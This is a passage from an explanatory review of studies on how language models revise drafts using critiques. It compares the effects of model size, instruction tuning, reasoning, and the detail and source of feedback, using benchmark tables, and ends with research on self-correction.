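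Giving the model all three kinds of feedback at once avoided these losses. When it handled them one at a time in separate prompts, the last one tended to have too much influence, and completeness varied by 7.9 points depending on the order. Yun and colleagues got the best overall results by training a version to reason about the feedback and question it before revising. This version scored 82.7 for faithfulness, 60.0 for completeness and 83.4 for conciseness. The comparisons don't include a revision without feedback, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback itself. The automatic evaluator that graded the revisions used the same method as the one that wrote the feedback, which may have inflated their scores.

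Models that revise well may also do little about faults that the feedback doesn't mention. When Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the items in a checklist, the models addressed those items accurately but still struggled with the rest. An annotator who names only the most important shortcoming, as in the 2023 experiment, may therefore get a summary with only that problem fixed.

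Critics can avoid part of this problem by editing the draft themselves. In *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025), the user corrects the faulty words directly and deletes whatever depended on them, and the model continues writing from there. The text before the correction can't change, because the model never rewrites it. Experts who used this method on machine-written summaries in their own fields reported less fatigue and more satisfaction than when they sent written comments. They gave the highest ratings to a combination of the two. That makes sense for summaries, since a wrong figure is quick to correct directly, but a complaint about the overall emphasis is easier to put in a comment.

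## Model size, instruction tuning and reasoning training

The idea that only large models can use a critique goes back to Scheurer and colleagues' word-removal test. They tried models of four sizes, measured by number of *parameters* (the values that training adjusts), and the results led them to choose the largest GPT-3 for their Reddit summaries.

### Removing words from a sentence

Software picked one to ten insults from a list of 25, added the words "nice person", and joined everything into a sentence such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The critique named one, two or three words to remove and said that the text should "otherwise be unchanged". There were about 1,350 cases, and a revision counted as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

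| Model | Smallest | About 1 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 38.5% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 1.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 35.8% |

These are the 2023 figures. The 2022 paper by Scheurer and colleagues reports nearly the same figures and concludes that only models with 175 billion parameters use feedback accurately.

One artificial task is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the scoring exaggerates the difference between model sizes. If a model handles each word of a 25-word sentence correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole sentence right 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). At 96% per word, that rises to 36%. A modest improvement in copying accuracy could therefore produce most of the rise from 8.2% to 38.5%, even if both models understood the critique equally well.

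Exact matching also gives the same score to a model that ignored the critique and one that deleted the right word but got the punctuation wrong. In the paper's example, the expected answer lacks a comma that the original sentence had. If that example is typical, some models failed because they left the rest of the sentence unchanged, as the critique asked.

Instruction tuning didn't help, but the prompt made little use of it. The prompt describes the ideal text and then breaks off after "You are", so the model only has to continue the sentence, which a base model already does. A prompt that asked for the change directly might have favoured the tuned versions.

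In the test, the smaller GPT-3 models couldn't reliably make even a trivial edit, and Saunders and colleagues saw the same trend on real summaries. But the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, also failed more than 60% of the time, so that size was hardly enough for reliable revision. Qwen3-8B's results on real user feedback show that much smaller models can now revise.

### Critiques taken from a checklist

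REFINEBENCH provides better evidence on the effect of model size because it uses harder problems and many more models. Lee and colleagues took its problems from Korean university entrance essays, the California bar exam, university mathematics and statistics, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items on average, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them.

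After each attempt, software turns the items that GPT-4.1 marked as unmet into the critique. For example, "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…". The model can revise up to four times. The table shows the share of problems passed by 8 of the 34 models.

| Model | First answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 15.9% | 30.1% |
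| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1% | 45.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, instruct | 20.9% | 63.0% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, thinking | 16.0% | 44.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 76.9% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 81.7% | 98.4% |

All the first answers are poor, so the final scores mostly reflect revision. The critiques matter, since without them no model improved by more than 2.6 points in the same number of turns.

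Among the Llama models, size makes a large difference at the lower end. The versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 1.8% and 20.9%, and the 70-billion version scored more than twice as high as the 8-billion one. The 405-billion version scored slightly lower than the 70-billion one. The instruct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about a year newer, beat both, although it has only 30 billion parameters and uses about a tenth of them for each token.

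The high scores should be read with care because the same checklist supplies both the critique and the grade. The model learns exactly which criteria it failed, in nearly the same words the grader will use. Some items also contain the solution. In one ecology problem, the model has to pick the three correct groups from eight numbered ones, and a checklist item gives the answer as 1, 4 and 8. A model that fails that item then receives the answer in its critique. Few human critics know the grading criteria this well, so Claude's 98.4% is probably far above what it would achieve with ordinary comments. Even with this much help, Llama 3.1 8B still failed 70% of the problems after four critiques that listed everything missing from its answer, which suggests a serious weakness in using critiques.

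REFINEBENCH reports less on how often revision makes answers worse. *CriticGen* (2026) reports this for several smaller models, which revised answers given a rubric item. Mistral-7B improved 57% of its answers on that item and made 27% worse. Qwen2.5-7B improved 69% and made 11% worse, while Qwen2.5-32B made only about 4% worse. The share made worse differs more between the two 7B models than between the two Qwen models, so model family is a better guide than size for choosing a reviser.

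### Critiques written by a program

A revision may fail because the critique is vague or incomplete, or because the grader applies different criteria. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed these possibilities in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by giving models writing tasks with rules that a program can check. After each draft, the program reports every remaining violation, and it also determines whether the task is complete. A model gets up to eight revisions.

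The three kinds of task have 480 cases each. *Exact length* requires the text to have a precise number of words and include a few specified words or phrases. *Word placement* requires certain words to appear, sometimes at set positions or at the ends of sentences. *Sentence limits* fix the number of sentences and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence. If a text is too long, the critique gives the current word count, the target and the number of words to cut.

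The table shows the share of cases that 11 of the 19 models had completed by the end.

| Model | Exact length | Word placement | Sentence limits | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
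| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.1% | 29.8% | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Exact length is the best test of revision, because no model met an exact length in more than 7.3% of its first drafts. Many of the successes on sentence limits involved no revision, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 96.5% of those limits at the first attempt. Even this model reached an exact length in only 32.4% of cases after one revision, but in 96.0% after four.

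Surprisingly, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, has a higher mean than the 70-billion-parameter Llama and several much newer commercial systems. This may be because it wrote drafts that were easier to fix. Jiang and colleagues checked this on 240 exact-length cases by giving the same drafts to Llama 3.1 8B and three somewhat larger models.

| Who wrote the draft | Llama 3.1 8B succeeded | The other model succeeded |
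|---|---|---|
| Llama | 76.2% | Qwen3 14B, 17.1% |
| Llama | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B, 33.8% |
| Llama | 76.2% | GLM-4 9B, 12.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama led by at least 42 points in every comparison, so its advantage didn't come from its drafts. It also led Gemma and Qwen in a smaller check with differently worded critiques. The experiment doesn't show where the skill comes from.

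Larger models seem to do better when their training is similar. The five Qwen3 models in the table with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters belong to one series, and their results improve with each increase in size on exact length and with nearly every increase on the other tasks. Between model families, differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size.

Very small models may be too weak to benefit from revision. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways for a model to improve itself on logic puzzles. In one, the model only judges whether its answers are right. In the other, it also writes feedback and revises, and the results become training data. Adding revision led to lower accuracy at 1 billion parameters, but at 12 billion the method with revision did nearly as well as training with access to the correct answers. Because each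 model wrote its own feedback, this doesn't show whether the small model wrote poor feedback or failed to use it well.

Larger models also don't necessarily use everything in a critique. *Feedback Friction* reports that all the models it tests, including frontier models, level off below the accuracy they would reach if they used the feedback fully.

### What instruction tuning changes

Word-count critiques have an advantage over most others because the requested change and the actual change are both numbers. If a summary has 40 words and should have 30, the request is −10, and a reviser that cuts four words has made a change of −4. Jiang and colleagues took fixed texts, asked models to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words, and recorded each model's median change for each request.

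Plotting the actual change in length against the requested change gives a *response curve*. A perfect reviser would produce a straight diagonal line. A flat stretch around zero means the model usually leaves the length unchanged when the request is small. A curve shallower than the diagonal means the model changes the length too little, and a steeper one means it changes the length too much.

Qwen3 32B can cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it, so both errors leave the text too short. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a median change of zero for every request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. This is an earlier release of the model that did so well on REFINEBENCH, run here without its reasoning mode, so skill at adding missing content may be a poor guide to skill at meeting a word count. Gemma 2 9B's typical change is fairly close to the one requested,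 but it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks because these don't accept near misses.

The curves fit new texts well. They were less useful for predicting the full eight-revision runs, where each model's own curve was off by an average of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all the models.

Instruction tuning had very different effects on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Base Llama changed the length in the right direction in 30.7% of cases and left it unchanged in 46.2%. After Meta's instruction tuning, those shares were 90.1% and 5.8%. For Qwen3 8B, tuning cut the share of edits that left the length further from the target from 47.3% to 14.2%, partly because the tuned model left the length unchanged more often (49.8% of cases, up from 35.9%).

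Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of both Llama versions just before they began to write. The classifiers could tell whether the text was too long or too short about 90% of the time for the base model and 88% for the tuned one, so the base model didn't lack this information. That isn't very surprising, since the critique states the direction, but it suggests that tuning mainly changed how the model used the information. Copying some of the tuned model's layers into the base model had a similar effect, raising the share of edits in the right direction from 25% to 81%. The combined model still completed only 10 of 120 tasks, so the ability to change length in the right direction is apparently much easier to transfer than the ability to stop at the right length.

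Instruction tuning usually has several stages, and some of them can be examined separately in the Tülu models, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the Llama 3.1 8B base model with a published recipe. The recipe applies supervised fine-tuning, then *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of answers where one is preferred to the other, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All the models in this table received the same plain-text prompts.

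| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Exact length | Word placement | Sentence limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | 4.4% | 21.9% | 29.0% |
| Tülu, preference optimisation | 15.0% | 25.2% | 42.5% |
| Tülu, verifiable rewards | 12.5% | 28.5% | 45.6% |
| Meta's instruct model | 47.7% | 46.5% | 91.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved compliance with sentence limits but helped little with anything else. The preference stage added most of the gain on exact length, and the last stage gave mixed results. Meta's version scored far higher than all of them. These models have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, yet their exact-length scores range from 0.6% to 47.7%. In the Qwen3 series, increasing the size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised the same score from 1.5% to 30.0%. On this task, training after pretraining made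 at least as much difference as a nineteenfold increase in size.

Formatting explains some of the difference between the tuned models. With the chat format that Meta designed for it, the instruct model's exact-length score rises from 47.7% to 79.0%. With its own format, the preference-trained Tülu model's score on sentence limits rises from 42.5% to 64.6%. A developer who sends critiques in the wrong format could easily underestimate a model's ability to revise.

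### Whether reasoning helps

In REFINEBENCH's closest comparison of a reasoning model with an instruct model, the reasoning model finished lower, even though it could work through a critique before rewriting its answer. The two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 have the same architecture and size, but the instruct version finished at 89.5% and the thinking version at 77.5%. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, had more correct first answers than Claude Opus 4.1 but finished nearly 20 points behind it.

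A second set of figures suggests that much of this gap may not be about revision. Lee and colleagues also report the average share of checklist items that each model satisfied, which makes it possible to work out how badly a model did on the problems it failed:

(average share of items satisfied − share of problems passed) / (100 − share of problems passed)

The instruct version satisfied 96.4% of items overall and passed 89.5% of problems. On the problems it failed, it therefore still satisfied (96.4 − 89.5) / (100 − 89.5), or about 66% of the items, so it was usually missing a few. The same calculation gives 21% for the thinking version and 10% for GPT-5. Both figures are lower than expected if the models had trouble with only one point in a critique.

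The most likely reason is that these models sometimes didn't produce a complete answer. Lee and colleagues limited outputs to 10,000 tokens, and such limits normally include the reasoning, so a model that reasons for too long is cut off before it finishes its answer. They acknowledge that a higher limit could change their results. A model that returned only the corrected part of its answer would also fail most of the checklist. Either problem would inconvenience users, but neither would mean that reasoning makes a model worse at understanding a critique.

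Incomplete answers don't explain every case. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning written by its R1 model, and this version reached 59.3%, compared with 69.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. On the problems it failed, it satisfied about 43% of the items, not much below the ordinary model's 51%. Learning to imitate long reasoning may have weakened its ability to follow instructions. But R1 itself reached 91.4%, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, reached 98.2%, so reasoning models can use critiques well.

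Evidence from programming is more favourable. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two models that don't reason first, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. The models revised Python and Java programs using the results of running them. The reasoning models kept solving more problems over many rounds, while the others often stopped improving after one or two.

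The paper attributes this to a better ability to interpret feedback. That may be right, but the paper measures the cumulative number of problems solved, and a model that is better at programming would also solve more problems over repeated attempts without feedback. Reasoning should help most with feedback such as test results, which can show that a program returns the wrong number but leave the reviser to work out why. There is less to work out when the critique, such as a checklist item, already says what to add.

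Reasoning training doesn't seem to teach a model everything it needs to use critiques. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers further trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. One version practised by discussing its attempts with a teacher model over several turns. Another practised on single attempts, as in ordinary reasoning training.

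Both versions then tried new kinds of problem with a teacher's comments. On a set of linguistics puzzles, the version that had practised with a teacher scored 56%, compared with 42% for the original model. It gained three to four points on programming and visual puzzles. The version trained on single attempts scored about the same as the original on all three. At least for this model, practice with comments improved its use of them, while more practice at solving problems alone didn't.

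Jiang and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models they ran themselves, wherever the software allowed it. This probably lowered the Qwen3 scores, since counting words is much easier when a model can reason before answering. It also means we can't tell from their table how much reasoning helps with exact critiques. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 differ from the small models in size, training and much else.

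### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of how well models released since September revise from critiques. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the strongest models in Jiang and colleagues' study, are a generation behind the newest models. An October paper by Yen and colleagues still includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash among its revisers.

The nearest evidence comes from *3DCodeEdit* (2026), in which models edit programs that generate 3D objects by following instructions, much like critiques that specify the edit. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passed all the checks on 30.4% of 312 tasks. Opus 5 passed 52.2% in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 passed 67.6% in September. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, passed 53.8%. On the type of edit that Opus 4.5 found hardest, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 76.9% in ten months.

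Results from even a year ago may therefore badly underestimate current models. But Opus 5 completed 99% of the word-count tasks and only about half of these edits, so a near-perfect score on simple, checkable rules is a poor predictor of how well a model will make a complicated change.

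## How the detail and source of a critique affect the revision

A critique that gives the exact number of words to cut leaves a reviser little to work out. Most critiques are less specific. Suppose the flatmate summary gives the deposit as £400 when the post lists £500. A reader could object to this error at four levels of detail.

| Information in the critique | Example | Work left for the reviser |
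|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | "There's a mistake in this." | Find the mistake and correct it |
| Where it is | "Check the second sentence." | Work out which detail is wrong and correct it |
| What is wrong | "That's not how much the deposit was." | Look up the right amount |
| How to fix it | "The deposit was £500." | Change the number |

The vaguest comment might be enough for a post this short, because the reviser can check every detail. The levels of detail also overlap for some faults. For example, "You left out her offer to repay" identifies the problem and more or less supplies the fix.

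### Adding detail to the same critique

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested three of these levels, all except location, on their planted errors. For each error, the model that planted it wrote three comments, one stating that the answer was wrong, one identifying the problem and one explaining the fix. The judge graded every revision against the full explanation, even when the reviser had seen only a vague comment.

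| Comment | Larger reviser fixed | Smaller reviser fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra level of detail added about three points for the larger reviser. The researchers tried the two vaguer kinds of comment on only 400 drafts each, so differences that small could partly be due to chance. The pattern is clearer for the smaller reviser. Explaining the fix added 15 points, nearly half of its total gain, so without that explanation it often couldn't correct a fault even when the comment identified it.

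In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used critiques that locate the errors in a summary. They split the work among three models. A small detector checks each sentence of the summary against the source document. For each flagged sentence, a critic quotes the faulty words, explains why they are wrong and suggests a fix. The reviser then gets all the comments at once, with an instruction to edit as little as possible.

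The researchers also tried weaker forms of feedback. In one, the reviser got only a general instruction to improve the flagged summaries. In another, the critic only quoted the faulty words. The table shows how often GPT-4 scored the revision above the draft. The percentages are low partly because many drafts had no errors to fix.

| Reviser | Help given | Short summaries improved | Longer summaries improved |
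|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General instruction | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | Full critique | 21% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | General instruction | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Full critique | 17% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | Location only | 13% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | Full critique | 16% | 18% |

On the longer summaries, adding the reason and the suggested fix to the location more than doubled the number of improvements, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reason from that of the fix. The critique made almost no difference to GPT-4, but GPT-4 was also its own critic, so the comments may have contained little that it couldn't work out while revising. The Llama reviser's critic, by contrast, had learned from examples written by GPT-4, a much stronger model.

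Capable models usually followed critiques that included an error's location, the reason it was an error and a fix. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 50 revisions from each model by hand and found that GPT-4 had incorporated an average of 92% of the points in the critiques. The fine-tuned Llama 3 incorporated 96%, and the older Llama 2 7B, also fine-tuned, incorporated 69%.

Detailed feedback helps more on problems that are hard for the reviser. *Feedback Friction* compares three kinds of feedback on wrong answers, with up to ten retries. The simplest is the sentence "The answer is wrong!" The other two are explanations of which step went wrong, one written by the revising model itself and the other by GPT-4.1 mini. In both cases, the model writing the explanation sees the correct answer and, if there is one, the worked solution.

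With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Those scores are 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with binary feedback. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 26.7 points is eight problems. The smaller gains on GPQA are probably due largely to its format. Its questions are multiple choice, so a model that knows its answer is wrong can try another option, which would explain how Maverick reached about 86% with binary feedback. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so ruling out one wrong answer barely helps. The detailed feedback may also have supplied some of the mathematics, because software masked the final answer wherever it appeared but left the intermediate steps in place.

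### Information the reviser doesn't have

A long, specific critique can still be useless. Yen and colleagues showed this with tasks that require specialist knowledge, where a model has to satisfy every item on a rubric it can't see. They gave five models 30 tasks each and counted how many requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt.

| What the model got after a failed attempt | Failed requirements repaired |
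|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
| A notice that the attempt had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a critic who hadn't seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a critic who had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Revising from critiques written without the rubric worked no better than making fresh attempts, because a critic may not guess what the rubric requires. In one task, the model acts as a strength coach for women, and a user on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires a refusal that explicitly gives the user's gender as the reason. A critic who hasn't seen the rubric would probably accept any polite refusal, or ask for changes that the grader ignores.

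For two of the five models, the critics also differed in style, because those with the rubric gave instructions and those without it asked questions. But for the other three, both critics asked questions, and access to the rubric still raised the repair rate by 28 to 42 points. So a critique can help without prescribing the fix. A strong model can infer that status labels must stay consistent when a critic asks whether they do.

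Even in the runs with the rubric, where the critiques were better, the five models met every requirement within five attempts on only 27% to 50% of the tasks.

*FeedEval* (2026) presents a model that rates feedback on essays. Small models improved the essays more when they revised them using feedback it rated highly, but the gains in organisation were marginal. The paper attributes this to the lack of a detailed rubric for organisation when the feedback was written. When GPT-5.1 rated the feedback instead, the comments it preferred didn't consistently lead to better revisions.

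Binary feedback works better if the reviser can work out the details it leaves out. Yen and colleagues tested this on 40 programming tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

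When told only that its code had failed, Sonnet solved 26 percentage points more of the tasks than it did with fresh attempts, and on a second set of 45 tasks it gained 17. DeepSeek and Qwen gained at most about three points on either set. The researchers attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to reason about why its code failed. That seems likely, since a programmer can often find a bug by rereading the problem and the program, whereas rereading can't reveal an item on a hidden rubric. But Sonnet could also see its old program, which it couldn't in the fresh attempts, so being told that the code failed may not account for the whole gain.

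### Faults that the critique leaves out

Most people who comment on a draft mention one or two flaws, even though it may have six. Lee and colleagues examined what happens to the unmentioned flaws by making half of each problem's checklist available as feedback and withholding the rest.

The models fixed the faults described in the feedback but mostly failed to fix those withheld from it, even over several turns. They may have treated the feedback as a complete list, or they may have looked for other faults and not found them.

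Another of the researchers' tests supports the second explanation. They gave two models the complete checklist and let them revise without any advice on how to satisfy it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the problems after four revisions, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. Llama 3.1 70B passed 48.2%, compared with 4.6%. So the models could fix many of their mistakes once they knew what a good answer had to contain.

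In the usual guided test, where the feedback lists only the items that the answer failed, the two models reached 94.7% and 69.7%. Knowing which requirements they had missed therefore added about another 20 points. A person with limited time and a capable reviser will probably get more from briefly mentioning every fault than from carefully explaining one.

### Whether the author matters

A critique's source can directly affect a model's revision only if the prompt reveals who wrote it. Otherwise, the same comment from a professor or a chatbot gives the model the same input. The source can still matter indirectly, because critics differ in what they know, which faults they notice and how clearly they explain them.

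*Feedback Friction* comes close to isolating the effect of who writes the feedback, because the revising model and GPT-4.1 mini wrote theirs from the same answer key. The revising model's own feedback was more useful than binary feedback but less useful than GPT-4.1 mini's. A better critic apparently writes more useful feedback from the same information, but this advantage may level off, since feedback from o4-mini and Claude 3.7 was only about as good as GPT-4.1 mini's in the paper's preliminary tests.

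Stronger models do not necessarily revise worse when they write their own critiques. In Yen and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 wrote their own critiques with access to the rubric and repaired 77.1% and 76.1% of the failed requirements. The other three models received critiques from GPT-5.2 and repaired 69.8% to 74.6%. The comparison is loose because the revising models also differed, and the tests did not measure self-correction without a rubric.

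A critic's feedback can help even when the critic is worse at the task than the reviser. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on 586 problems in reasoning, programming and household decisions. Of the models compared as critics, CodeLlama-34B-Instruct was the worst at solving the problems, yet its feedback improved the answers of GPT-3.5, a stronger model.

The kind of problem a critic tends to look for can affect the revision more than the critic's size. Wadhwa and colleagues gave the same Llama 3 8B reviser comments from several critics. With comments from SelFee 13B, which was trained to assess overall quality, 12% of the short summaries got better and 31% got worse. With comments from an 8-billion-parameter critic trained to describe factual errors, 16% got better and 2% got worse. The general critics tended to comment on missing details even when asked about accuracy,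 so a reviser that followed those comments was not fixing factual errors.

Training a small critic also worked much better when a separate model detected the errors. A Llama 3 critic trained to both find and describe errors reported no error in 99% of the sentences where human annotators had explained one. When the detector chose the sentences, the critic described the same error as the annotator 58% of the time. GPT-4 did better without the detector (76% compared with 61%), presumably because it could catch errors that the detector missed.

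### Experts, paid annotators and ordinary users

There is much less evidence on different kinds of human critic. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models revised essays written by people and were given comments from experts. The comments made the models' revisions less alike, which suggests that the comments had some effect. But this only measures variety, and a revision could be distinctive without doing what the expert asked.

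Paid annotators wrote the critiques in Scheurer and colleagues' summary experiment. Unlike a typical user, they had time to read the whole post and were instructed to identify the summary's most important shortcoming.

Ordinary users often write comments that reflect their own needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback from chat logs, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to anyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. A personal request can be good feedback, but a revision based on it is hard to grade without knowing what that person wanted.

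This may be one reason results with user feedback are mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of users' comments could improve a model more than just knowing whether each comment was positive or negative. The content helped on short test questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones.

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to simulate both expert and novice feedback on code. The "expert" compares the code with a correct solution and explains what to change, while the "novice" mostly puts error messages into plain English and sometimes adds a guess.

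With the expert's comments and the compiler's messages, CodeLlama 7B went from solving 21.8% of the tasks to solving 55.2% over ten rounds, above GPT-4's 46.0% on its first attempt. But the same model wrote both kinds of comment, so "expertise" here means access to the solution. A real expert reviewing new code has no solution to consult and has to rely on judgement.

### What simulated critiques leave untested

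In most recent studies of guided revision, a model or program writes the critiques from an answer key, a rubric or a record of the planted fault. This is partly because human critiques are expensive. Wang and colleagues found that people took an average of 96 seconds to write feedback for one turn, which costs about $90 per 100 comments at US wages. They estimated that their simulated feedback cost roughly 7% of that, and Han and colleagues put theirs at about 1.5%. Simulation also makes the experiment easier to repeat.

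Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that GPT-4's comments can reasonably substitute for human ones. The models they tested scored 2 to 17 points higher with GPT-4's comments than when the user said only "Your answer is wrong". In a separate check, human raters found GPT-4's comments as helpful as human ones, and the models did as well with them. For problems with one correct answer, it probably matters little whether a human wrote the comment if the information is the same. This is less certain for an essay or a summary, where a person also contributes their own view of what the text should be.

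When a simulated critic writes from the answer key, its critique agrees with the grader by design and rarely misses a fault that the grader will count. Human critics miss many of these faults, and a reviser will probably leave most of the missed ones unfixed. A reviser may also follow a real user's comment exactly and still disappoint the user, because the comment described the problem badly or the user wanted something else.

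Simulated comments may also be easier to understand than comments from real users, who often react to a vague sense that something is wrong. Even when Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked for short, casual comments, the model writing them had access to the exact words it had changed.

Fix rates are lower with real feedback than with comments on planted errors. The rate drops from 95.6% to 89% for the larger reviser and from 80.8% to 53% for the smaller one. The real drafts probably had faults that were harder to fix, and the judge was less reliable on those drafts, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the comments.

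A better test would take one set of drafts, collect comments on them from experts, paid annotators, ordinary users and models, and give all the comments to the same reviser. None of these studies did that. At the 2023 rate, 1,000 human comments would cost about $900, although experts would charge more. Grading the revisions would be harder, since each critic would have to judge whether the model had done what they meant.

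## Self-correction: finding an error compared with repairing it

If models could find and fix their own mistakes, people would spend less time writing critiques. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether they can. Part of the disagreement comes from treating self-correction as one ability, when a model has to notice an error, locate it, and repair it, and may fail at any of these steps.

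### Self-Refine and the reply to it

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, made the best-known early case that models can improve their own work. Their method uses separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give specific feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. Each prompt includes a few worked examples, and the model has access to all its earlier drafts and comments. The cycle repeats up to four times, or until the model indicates that nothing more needs changing.

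They tried seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The table shows four of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Measure | Draft | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Make a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Reply in a conversation | Judges' preference | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Solve school maths problems | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

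In the conversation result, judges preferred the revised reply about three times out of four. The improvement is less dramatic than it looks, because the two figures are shares of a single comparison. They add up to 100%, so no improvement would have meant 50% each.

Self-correction barely improved ChatGPT's answers to maths problems. The model got about a quarter of the problems wrong, yet its feedback on 94% of its answers was "everything looks good". The gain rose to more than 5% when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong. Even in this optimistic paper, the model could repair some mistakes that it couldn't find.

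Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that much of the early evidence for self-correction was flawed. Two methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used an answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and questions | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides when to stop |
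|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, accuracy couldn't fall, which is true of any study that retries only wrong answers. Without it, accuracy fell in every row of the table. GPT-3.5's accuracy probably fell so sharply on the common-sense questions partly because they are multiple choice and the wrong options often look relevant. The prompt also asked the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some.

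More neutral prompts lowered accuracy less. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", its maths accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200. Asking it for "any serious problems" lowered accuracy to 88.0%. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% with the first prompt and to 43.5% with the second. None of the prompts they tried raised accuracy.

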